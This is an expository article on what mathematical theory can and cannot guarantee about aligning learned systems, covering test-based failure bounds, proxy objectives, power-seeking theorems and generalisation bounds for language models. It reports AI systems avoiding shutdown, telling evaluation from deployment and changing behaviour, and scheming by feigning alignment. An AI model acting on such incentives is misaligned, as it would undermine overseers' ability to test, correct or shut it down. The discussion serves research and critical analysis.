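# What mathematical theory can and cannot deliver for aligning learned systems

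## What people ask of mathematical theory in alignment

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Most of the work is experimental. Researchers train a system, watch how it behaves and adjust the training. A smaller part is mathematical and draws on learning theory (the study of when success on examples carries over to new ones), complexity theory, statistical physics, game theory and geometry. It studies learned systems, which are models whose behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to data or reward rather than from rules written by a programmer. Some people want mathematics to guarantee that such a system is safe. Others want a theory that predicts what training will produce, or an exact statement of a problem that researchers have so far described only loosely. A result that meets one of these requests often does little to meet the other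 two.

### How training works

Nearly all of today's prominent learned systems are neural networks. A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that takes an input x, such as a photograph or text, and computes an output using a long list of adjustable numbers θ, called parameters or weights. The largest networks have trillions of weights. A network computes its output in a sequence of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function.

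According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), four things determine what training produces: the architecture (how the layers fit together), the data, the task and the learning rule. The task is expressed as a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on the data. The usual learning rule, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size, or learning rate.

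Suppose a toy network has one weight w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 1 the loss is 4 and its slope is −4, so a gradient descent step with learning rate η = 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. Repeated steps move w towards 3. In a real network, training updates all the weights at once using small random batches of data, and the loss has no single lowest point.

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, partly by reinforcement learning, which uses a score, the reward, instead of a known right answer. A person or program scores the result of the model's actions, and training adjusts the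 weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The system's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions.

An experimenter can observe the whole training process, including every weight and gradient, so Simon and colleagues see its complexity as the obstacle to understanding it.

### Proxies and new inputs

Gradient descent lowers whatever loss the developer wrote down, which is seldom what the developer cares about. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy, the measurable objective that stands in for it during training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, focuses on what a system is trying to do. Its goal, which it calls intent alignment, is to train models to be helpful and honest, whereas a badly trained model might try to manipulate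 or deceive.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's main example is a self-driving car. The true objective is safe and comfortable driving, which nobody knows how to write as a loss, so engineers use a proxy and train the network to imitate human drivers. In an illustrative case, a hazard appears in one scene out of 100,000, and model A gives a 50 per cent chance to the path that hits it. This adds about 0.69 to A's loss in those scenes, or 0.000007 averaged over all scenes. If A also predicts human steering on wide, empty roads slightly better than model B, by 0.001 per scene, that gain is more than a hundred times larger than the loss from the hazard. The proxy therefore ranks A above B, even though A is more likely to hit the hazard.

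Mathematics is nearly an exception, since a sound proof checker accepts exactly the valid proofs. But the formal statement being proved may not be the one intended. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician meant. The tool's benchmark could also mislead if it consists mostly of short template problems, as could its final test if the problems reuse substitutions from the training problems.

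Even if the proxy were right on every training example, a harder problem would remain. A large network has an enormous number of weight settings that fit the training data perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs, and training finds only one of them. Levine cites a result of Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions, even a random one. A cow detector whose training images show cows only on grass may have learned to detect grass, and will then miss a cow on sand. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still played skilfully but kept running right instead of going for the coin.

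In both cases, a held-out test drawn from the same source as the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the two rules agree on that source. They give different answers only under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which a system was trained or tested and those it later receives.

### What ten thousand clean tests establish

Testing is the obvious alternative to theory, so it is worth working out how much it can deliver. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests on a finished network, each an independent draw from one fixed source of inputs, and sees no failure. Let p be the true failure rate on that source. The chance of 10,000 clean results is (1 − p)^10,000. Now look for the largest p at which a clean run would still turn up one time in twenty:

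(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives 10,000 × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and for small p the logarithm is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 in 10,000. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the general form, the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n observations, a good estimate is that its rate is below 3/n. The 95 per cent confidence level describes the method, meaning that if the true rate were above 3 in 10,000, fewer than one in twenty such test runs would pass without the event.

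If a network passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot establish that. A network that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 90 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 tests, yet it would fail about 10,000 times in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

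Actual test sets are smaller than the one in this example. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that typical evaluations use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. They get more information from each query by estimating how likely it is to produce the bad behaviour over many sampled answers, whereas an ordinary test records only whether one answer was bad. They then extrapolate the upper tail of those probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is progress on scale, but the method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution.

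Without that assumption, the bound of 3 in 10,000 no longer holds. Suppose one kind of request always triggers a failure and makes up one in 100,000 requests in the test source. The tests will probably miss it. If hostile users then discover it and it grows to one in 100 requests, the failure rate is 1 per cent, about 33 times the bound. If the test source contains no such requests, no number of tests from it will reveal the failure. The model can also cause a difference between test and use. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

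### Guarantee, prediction, exact statement

The first request is for a guarantee, which tests cannot supply. A guarantee is a proved statement that a property holds whenever certain listed assumptions hold. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, contrasts evaluations, which can only reveal failures, with theory that aims to prove whether safe alignment is achievable at all. Besides a correct proof, a useful guarantee needs a property that people care about and assumptions that somebody can check on the actual system. Its bound must also be tight enough to matter, since a theorem that limits the failure rate to at most 100 per cent rules nothing out.

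A predictive theory succeeds if it gives a number in advance, for a system that wasn't used to build the theory, and the measurement agrees. Simon and colleagues give an example already in use. Under the standard way of scaling a network's initial weights and step sizes, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. A theory of very wide networks yields another scaling under which the best rate barely changes, so engineers can tune the rate on a small, cheap model and use it for a large one. Such a theory may have exceptions and still be useful. For alignment, the goal would be to predict which rule a network will learn from given training data, such as whether to head for the coin or the right-hand wall. According to Levine, researchers can at present only observe this after the fact.

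The third and most modest request is to turn a worry into a question with a definite answer. People easily undervalue this step, but no one can prove or predict anything about the worry without it. Levine does this for the coin. He shrinks the game to one dimension, places the coin at random in a fraction ε of the training episodes, and considers a two-layer network trained to imitate optimal play. He then asks for the probability, over the random starting weights, that the network follows the wrong rule when the two rules disagree. For linear policies, the answer is known to depend on how the input encodes the scene, not on the starting weights. For networks of finite width, the question is open for every ε, even at width two.

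Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attempt the same for alignment as a whole with a framework called Aligned-PAC. They replace the single proxy with a population of requirements, each consisting of a loss ℓ, a distribution D of inputs and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. A system h fails a requirement when the average of ℓ(h, x) over inputs x from D exceeds τ, and the aim is to minimise the probability of failing a randomly drawn requirement. In the driving example, a hazard requirement is then judged separately, so good performance on empty roads cannot make up for failing it. Alignment becomes a question of whether success on the requirements used in training extends to others from the same population.

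An exact statement of an alignment worry succeeds if a proof, a counterexample or a computation could settle it and if the answer would bear on the worry. Aligned-PAC clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on whether the population of requirements captures what people intend, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open. All their guarantees are relative to the choice of that population.

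### Three distinctions

A worst-case claim covers every instance, however contrived, while an average-case claim covers typical instances drawn from a stated distribution. A worst-case bound on how well a network generalises must also hold for the randomly labelled data described above, where there is nothing to learn and good performance on fresh examples is impossible. The bound therefore can't guarantee good performance on real photographs either. An average-case theory can use the regularities of real data and often gives sharp answers, but its claims don't cover inputs someone has searched for to break the system, because those inputs aren't drawn from the stated distribution.

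The second distinction is between asymptotic and finite claims. An asymptotic claim describes what happens once some quantity is large enough. A finite claim gives numbers for a stated size, as the rule of three does. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's results show how much the two can differ. They give two methods for estimating how much worse a system does on the whole population of requirements than on its training requirements. For an error of at most ε, the simple method needs a number of test examples that grows like 1/ε³. The refined one grows like 1/ε², and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But with the sample sizes set out in their proofs, at 95 per cent confidence and ε = 0.01, the simple method needs about 70 million examples and the refined one about 440 million. The refined method needs fewer examples only when ε is below roughly 0.0015.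 Tighter proofs might shrink the constants behind these figures, but a reader who saw only the growth rates would choose the wrong method for most practical purposes.

Finally, a claim can be about one network, a training procedure, or a supervision protocol, the scheme by which people or weaker systems judge and reward a stronger one. The 10,000 tests concern one network with its weights fixed. If the developer uses the results to retrain it, the bound does not carry over to the new weights. Levine's coin problem concerns a training procedure, since the question is how often networks trained in a certain way go wrong. A claim about a protocol, for example, could be that honesty is the best strategy when two AI systems debate before a human judge. Such a claim does not establish what training will produce. Resolution, a nonprofit founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and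 the research group Timaeus, points out that safe equilibria in debate are of no use if practical training cannot reach them.

These distinctions also separate three groups whose work comes up repeatedly in this field. ARC rejects an alignment algorithm as soon as its researchers think of one plausible way it could eventually fail. This lets them rule out most proposals on paper, though they admit they may miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models. Simon and colleagues, who call their programme learning mechanics, expect accurate average-case predictions of aggregate quantities and prioritise these over rigorous worst-case bounds. Resolution wants principled reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligence, to be confident that the alignment researchers observe in situations they control will carry over to situations they do not. It would ideally like a proof but expects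 to settle for much less. Part of its plan is to prove asymptotic guarantees that a training protocol will make the chance of unsafe behaviour tolerably low given enough training time and data. It plans to prove these from assumptions about the training process, rather than for neural networks, and then try to bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

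## The assumptions between a theorem and a trained system

A theorem holds for whatever object its assumptions describe, and in alignment theory that object is nearly always simpler than a trained network. This difference, the assumption gap, is often hard to see because people use words like "agent" and "learner" both in theorems and for trained systems. Seven idealisations account for most of the gap, and each leaves out a different fact about networks.

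### Seven idealisations

Theorems about agents often assume an optimal policy, one that collects the highest expected reward its environment allows. Training does not guarantee such a policy, because gradient descent stops at whatever weights it has reached. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the game's first room, whatever values the experimenter assigns to the items it could collect.

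Theorems often also assume unlimited compute. Montezuma's Revenge has five actions, so there are 5^1000, or about 10^699, ways to play 1,000 steps. A theorem about the best of these assumes that the agent can find it, but a trained network does only a fixed amount of arithmetic each time it runs.

A fully Bayesian learner gives every hypothesis a starting probability and revises them all by Bayes's rule as evidence arrives, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single setting of the weights. Theorems about Bayesian learners usually also assume that the true hypothesis is one of those the learner considers. Suppose a learner thinks a coin lands heads either 40 or 70 per cent of the time, with equal starting odds, and the coin is fair. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds favour 40 per cent by about 800 to 1. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, they are about 10^29 to 1. More data here makes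 the learner more certain of a false hypothesis. Nobody knows how to check whether a network's possible weight settings include a correct account of the world it will act in. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic.

Much of learning theory assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. *Beyond the Black Box* identifies this assumption as a basic problem for theories of language models, whose training text comes from many sources of uneven quality. The text also contains many duplicates and near-duplicates, which developers try to remove. Duplicates in a test set weaken the conclusions it supports. If 10,000 test questions are 1,000 questions repeated ten times each, a test with no failures supports a failure bound of 3 in 1,000, rather than the 3 in 10,000 that the rule of three would give for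 independent questions. In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions determine what data it sees next, so the distribution changes with every update.

Theories of supervision often assume that humans are rational, in the economic sense of behaving as if they maximise the expected value of some utility function, so that their choices reveal what they want. Real supervisors get tired and approve answers they cannot check, and training fits the network to those approvals. Even if a person is perfectly rational, inferring what they want from their choices requires further assumptions. Someone who goes out in the rain without an umbrella may enjoy getting wet or may think it is dry, and Levine notes that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions, even in principle.

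Finally, many results assume a small, fully known environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. A deployed language model sees only some text, and the people and computers it interacts with may be in any of a vast number of states.

### The power-seeking theorem

The best-known assumption gap in alignment theory concerns power. Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that most intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* using a Markov decision process. In this model, an agent moves between states, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets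 how much the agent values later rewards.

Suppose an agent can stop in end state A, where it will stay forever, or move to a hub that leads to end states B, C and D. Each state's reward is an independent random draw from the same distribution. The agent cares about its average reward over the long run, so it should go to the end state with the highest reward. By symmetry, each of the four has a one in four chance of being that state, so there is a three in four chance that the best policy goes to the hub.

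Counting arrangements removes the need for the independence assumption. Any four different rewards, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. In 6 of them the 10 is on A, which favours stopping, and in the other 18 it is behind the hub. Swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D turns each assignment that favours stopping into one that favours the hub. No two of these swaps produce the same assignment, so three assignments favour the hub for each one that favours stopping.

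Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of the best reward an agent can obtain from the next step onwards, rescaled for the discount rate γ. They exclude the state's own reward because the agent can no longer influence it. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, A has power 1/2, the average of one draw. The hub has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Going to the hub is "power-seeking" in this sense, which covers keeping options open as well as acquiring control over others.

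Their main theorem generalises the swap. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where exchanging the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Provided that the other outcomes worth choosing share no states with either set, at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. "Most" in the paper therefore means at least half of the permutations, leaving aside ties. Shutdown is usually a single end state, and an agent that avoids it can reach many other outcomes, so Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally prevent their own deactivation if they physically could.

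The result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions because the route to the more powerful state is a detour.

### Counting reward functions

The theorem does not cover training. It is a count of reward functions, all weighted equally, and the developers of a real system do not pick one at random. The result depends on this weighting. If the reward of A is uniform between 0 and c, with c at least 1, and the other rewards stay uniform between 0 and 1, the hub is the best choice with probability 3/(4c). This is the original three quarters at c = 1, one half at c = 1.5, and three eighths at c = 2.

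The theorem still holds at c = 2. If the wider range belongs to B, C or D, the hub's chance is seven eighths, so three of the four arrangements favour the hub. But a developer who wants the system to accept shutdown would choose the fourth. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are likelier to be specified than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be right, but the theorem does not establish it.

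Going from the reward function to the policy is a further step because, as Levine points out, an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially away from the training environment. The agent that kept running right when the coin had moved is an example. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates two claims in its argument that advanced AI would tend to seek power. The first is that many goals provide an incentive to seek power, and the second is that training would reinforce such goals. The theorem supports the first claim, but the second depends on what training does.

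Turner drew on the theorem in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, to suggest that only a very small set of objectives would avoid catastrophe if an AI maximised them over outcomes.

### Extending the result to trained agents

Turner and Tadepalli remove the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from outcome A to a set B if permuting the setting can turn a choice of A into a choice from B. If there are n such permutations for every setting that leads to A, and different permutations never produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the hub example n is 3. An agent that ignores its rewards and picks an end state at random also goes to the hub three times in four. An agent that always stops,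 whatever its rewards, is not retargetable and does not tend to go to the hub.

The theorem's prediction depends heavily on what is permuted. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it climbs down the ladder at once. If the agent chooses by rewards attached to its five immediate actions, four out of five permutations of those rewards lead it to do something else and die. If it chooses by rewards attached to eventual outcomes, most permutations lead it down the ladder, because a living player can reach far more outcomes than a dead one. The theorem covers both agents, so applying it to a trained system requires knowing which description fits.

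The paper comes closest to actual training in an argument about an algorithm that can explore three rooms beyond the first. The first room contains a key and the others a sword. If the reward for the key is higher, the trained agent stays in the first room. Swapping the two rewards sends it out for the sword, so at least half of the reward settings make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better algorithms are more retargetable because they can learn to reach more outcomes. They also suggest that advanced training would produce agents that seek power in the real world, but they label this speculation, and it assumes that different rewards would instil different internal goals.

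Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training directly. They consider the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. In the coin game, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and it can no longer reach any state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so permuting them in a compatible reward function gives another compatible one. If there are n states to which the agent can keep returning, and γ is high enough, then at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 99 per cent when n is 99.

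The result depends heavily on two of its assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar let the shutdown state give its reward only once, while other states can give theirs repeatedly, and they require all rewards to be nonnegative, so visiting another state never lowers the agent's total reward. If every state instead gives a reward of −1 per visit, as when a designer penalises delay, shutting down gives a total of −1 and continuing gives a lower total, so every permutation favours shutdown.

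They also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Levine's coin problem gives a reason to doubt this, since the encoding of the scene, rather than chance, determines which rule a linear policy learns there. Krakovna and Kramar want future work to relax or check this assumption, as well as the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all.

### The dispute over counting

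Turner became more cautious about such uses of his results. He and Tadepalli had already warned in a footnote to their paper that reward changes a network through its gradients but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in unfamiliar conditions. He now considers optimal policies a misleading frame for alignment, though he still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that choose actions for their outcomes. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he rejects Bostrom's description of reinforcement learning as creating a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. He also rejects the counting argument for scheming, the idea that a model will probably pretend to be aligned because so many possible goals would give it a reason to. He thinks this argument provides almost no evidence about what current training methods will produce.

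A bare count of the functions or goals that fit the training data is an unreliable guide to what training will produce. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and a network trains on 900 of them. Then 2^100 functions fit the training data perfectly, and on the remaining 100 inputs they are right half the time on average. If training picked among them at random, networks would usually do about as well as chance on those inputs. Networks do generalise, so training must strongly favour some functions over others, and the same could be true of goals.

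One reply to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objects that the people best known for counting arguments do not endorse the version the post criticises, which counts functions. That is a fair point, but any other version still needs to weight each possibility by how likely training is to produce it, and the power-seeking theorems don't provide those weights. The post's objection to counting also doesn't show that training favours safe goals. Training could favour power-seeking ones, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues.

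Philosophers have argued over the same gap. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to the leading theorems and concludes that the theorems fail to establish the kind of instrumental convergence that arguments for existential risk need. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is limited in how well it can predict the behaviour of future agents. It argues that the thesis predicts better if agents have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It also grants that results relying on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to Bostrom's general claim, which brings it closer to Thorstad's position.

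### Judging whether a theorem is relevant

None of the seven idealisations is ever exactly true, so it is more useful to ask how quickly a theorem's conclusion weakens as an assumption fails than to point out that the assumption is false. A theorem of Richens and Everitt, which Levine describes, does well by this measure. Suppose treatment P works only if a hidden variable is 1, and treatment Q only if it is 0. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent α, and watches which treatment it picks. An agent that switches from Q to P at α = 0.4 must be treating P as 1.5 times as effective as Q when each works, since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The experimenter can repeat this across many interventions to recover the agent's causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its score. The theorem also covers imperfect agents. If the agent falls short of the best achievable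 score by at most δ under each intervention, the error in the recovered model is bounded, and for small δ the bound grows in proportion to δ.

In the hub example with uniform rewards and γ below 1, stopping is worth the reward of A, and the hub route is worth (1 − γ) times the hub's own reward plus γ times the best reward behind it. The chance that the hub route is better is 1/2 + γ/4. At γ = 0.9 this is 72.5 per cent, only slightly below the 75 per cent it approaches as γ approaches 1. The result is much more sensitive to the assumption about rewards, since widening the range for A by half removes the tendency to favour the hub altogether. Idealisations that are limits, such as infinitely wide networks, need a similar check of how close a network of practical size comes to the limit.

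It also matters whether anyone can measure the assumption. In the Richens and Everitt theorem, researchers can estimate δ by testing the agent wherever the best score is known. They can test retargetability by swapping two rewards, retraining and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They could check Krakovna and Kramar's random draw in a small game by training many agents from different starting weights and counting how many seem to follow each goal. For a large language model, there is no agreed way to list the goals compatible with its training or to estimate how likely each one is. An assumption that nobody can measure may still be true, but a number that depends on it, such as the 99 per cent above, shouldn't be read as a forecast.

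A theorem can still explain something when its assumptions are false. Economists' theorems about rational choice don't describe any actual person, but they explain why someone with circular preferences can be led to pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with. The power-seeking theorems explain that very different goals can favour the same action because more of the possible outcomes can be reached through it. This holds for many agents that are far from optimal, as long as their choices depend on outcomes and their training could have aimed them at different ones. It also explains why DQN shows no such tendency in Montezuma's Revenge, where no change to the item rewards gets it out of the first room.

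## Learning theory and guarantees of generalisation

Statistical learning theory assumes less about the learner than the power-seeking theorems do. The learner need not be optimal or rational, and most results hold for any source of examples, as long as the source is fixed and the examples are drawn from it independently. Under those conditions the theory gives numerical guarantees. Until recently these were useless for large neural networks, and the best ones now available cover only the loss on the next token.

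### Choosing before and after seeing the data

A hypothesis h is one candidate rule, such as a network with particular weights, and the class H is the set of all candidates. The true error R(h) is the average loss on the source, and the training error R̂(h) is the average loss on m training examples. Every loss is between 0 and 1. A learner is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if for any accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ, some number of examples is enough for it to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose true error is within ε of the best in H. For a given ε and δ, the same number must work for every source.

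Start with a single hypothesis that someone picked before drawing the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that its training error is off by more than ε:

P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

A learner picks its hypothesis after seeing the data, and among many poor hypotheses a few will do well on the training examples by luck. The usual remedy is to require that no hypothesis in H has a misleading training error, a condition known as uniform convergence. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any misleading training error is at most 2|H| exp(−2mε²), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

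m = (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

With this many examples, the hypothesis with the lowest training error has a true error within 2ε of the best in the class.

Suppose a network has a million parameters of 8 bits each. There are 2^8,000,000 ways to set them, so ln|H| is about 5.5 million. The formula then requires about 1.1 billion examples to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that training error is within 5 percentage points of true error. If the developer instead trains the network on whatever data there is and then tests it on fresh examples, |H| is 1, and the same guarantee requires only about 740 fresh examples. The earlier example of 10,000 clean tests was of this second kind.

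Researchers wanted the training bound because it would explain why learning works and let a developer work out in advance how much data is enough. A held-out test is much easier to carry out, but it comes after training and covers only one finished network.

### Networks that fit noise

At this accuracy the formula requires about 1,100 examples per 8-bit parameter, far more than any large network gets. For an Inception network with 1.6 million 32-bit parameters, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the formula limits the gap between training and true error to about 1,900 percentage points. The gap can never exceed 100 points, so this bound rules nothing out, and theorists call such bounds vacuous.

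VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are subtler measures of a class than its size. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class's members can label in every possible way, and the Rademacher complexity is how well its best member can match random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that large networks do not score low on these measures, so the measures do not explain why such networks generalise. They trained the Inception network on CIFAR-10, and it got 100 per cent of the training images and 86 per cent of the test images right. When they replaced every training label with a random one and changed nothing else, the network still fitted 100 per cent of the training labels but got only 9.8 per cent of the test images right, which is about chance. On ImageNet, with over a million images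 and 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95 per cent of random labels.

A bound that does not depend on the data must be at least as large as the 90-point gap in the second run, so it cannot explain the 14-point gap in the first. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether good test accuracy depended on regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting. When they switched off weight decay and data augmentation, test accuracy fell only from 89 to 86 per cent.

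*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why we can't rescue the classical account by supposing that training confines a network to a small set of simple functions, even if the architecture permits more. A network confined in this way would have failed to fit the random labels. Any simplicity must therefore depend on the data.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, questioned uniform convergence itself. By then researchers had replaced parameter counts in their bounds with quantities such as the distance the weights travel during training. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a five-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that this distance grows with the size of the training set. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while two leading bounds rose by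 a factor of nearly 5. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches.

They also constructed cases in which uniform convergence provably fails. In the simplest, each input has a clear signal in a few coordinates and noise in very many others. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent learns the signal, plus a faint trace of the noise in its training examples. The trace hardly affects its predictions on fresh inputs, so its error there is tiny. But for every training set there is an equally likely one with all the noise reversed, and on that set the same classifier gets every example wrong. Since uniform convergence requires every classifier that training might produce to do about as well on the sample as on the source, the best bound it can give is a gap of nearly 100 per cent. The cases are artificial, and the result does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained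 with explicit regularisation, but it shows that a tighter definition of the class is not always enough.

### Charging a network for its description

The derivation above treats all hypotheses alike. Suppose instead that, before seeing any data, someone gives each hypothesis a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to 1, and allots it a share δP(h) of the permitted chance of failure. The same argument then gives, for all hypotheses at once,

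R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

Equal weights give back the finite-class bound, while unequal weights allow a stronger guarantee for hypotheses judged plausible in advance. A convenient choice is P(h) = 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the number of bits in a compressed description of the network. The bound then guarantees a small gap for a network with a short description. It can distinguish the two Inception runs, because the description of a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels must be long enough to encode them, while a network that has found a pattern may have a much shorter one.

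PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single networks to probability distributions over networks. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how far the distribution chosen after training differs from the one fixed before training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) credits Dziugaite and Roy with using this approach in 2017 to obtain a non-vacuous bound for a neural network, by searching for the distribution that made the bound smallest.

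Compression soon extended the approach to larger problems. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reports that its bounds are far from tight but would be sharp if a network with 90 per cent training accuracy and 70 per cent test accuracy could be compressed to 30 KiB. With 1.2 million images, the formula above gives such a network a gap of about 27 points, so its true error would be at most 37 per cent, compared with a measured 30 per cent. The method had reached roughly ten times that size, at which the formula allows an error of 94 per cent. By 2022 better compression had brought the certified ImageNet error of one network down to 40.9 per cent.

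A developer can also get a short description by keeping the network fixed and choosing only its prompt. For a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ln|H| is about 216, and the 5-point guarantee needs 44,000 examples, compared with 1.1 billion for the million weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) goes further by giving more weight in advance to likelier prompts.

### Bounds for language models

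Generalisation bounds are harder to prove for language models because the tokens in a document are not independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated whole documents as the independent examples. But a modern model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so it had to be compressed severely to get a bound. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the compressed models generated poor text. That paper used individual tokens instead, of which there are far more, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models of 70 billion parameters.

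A token-level bound limits how much a model's average loss could rise if each next token in the training text were redrawn from the true distribution of what might follow, with the preceding text unchanged. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens this bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter, stored at 3 bits per parameter, the bound is about 1.8 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Training loss is around 2, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing among 50,000 tokens. The guarantee is informative but loose, since a loss of 2 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14 per cent, and a loss of 3.8 to about 2 per cent.

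Most of that gap comes from the number of bits per training token, which does not shrink with scale if every parameter takes the same number of bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids counting parameters. It trains two copies of a model from the same starting weights. The teacher trains on real text. The student generates many candidate batches of text from a reproducible random seed, and the teacher selects which batch the student trains on. The starting weights, the seed and the list of choices are enough to rebuild the student. Each choice takes few bits to record if the two models make nearly the same predictions, so the description contains roughly the information the student needed from the teacher.

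For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, this comes to around 1 bit per parameter, and the figure falls as models grow. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit storage, even when Qiu and colleagues generously assumed that storing weights at 4 bits loses no accuracy. For a 247-million-parameter model that predicts text character by character, the certified gap in loss is 0.26 nats, compared with a loss of about 4.6 nats from guessing among its 96 characters. This means, with 99 per cent confidence, that the model's typical probability for the right character is at most about 23 per cent lower on redrawn text than in training. The bound also gets one prediction qualitatively right. When a model trains repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound is best after about one pass and then worsens as the model begins to memorise.

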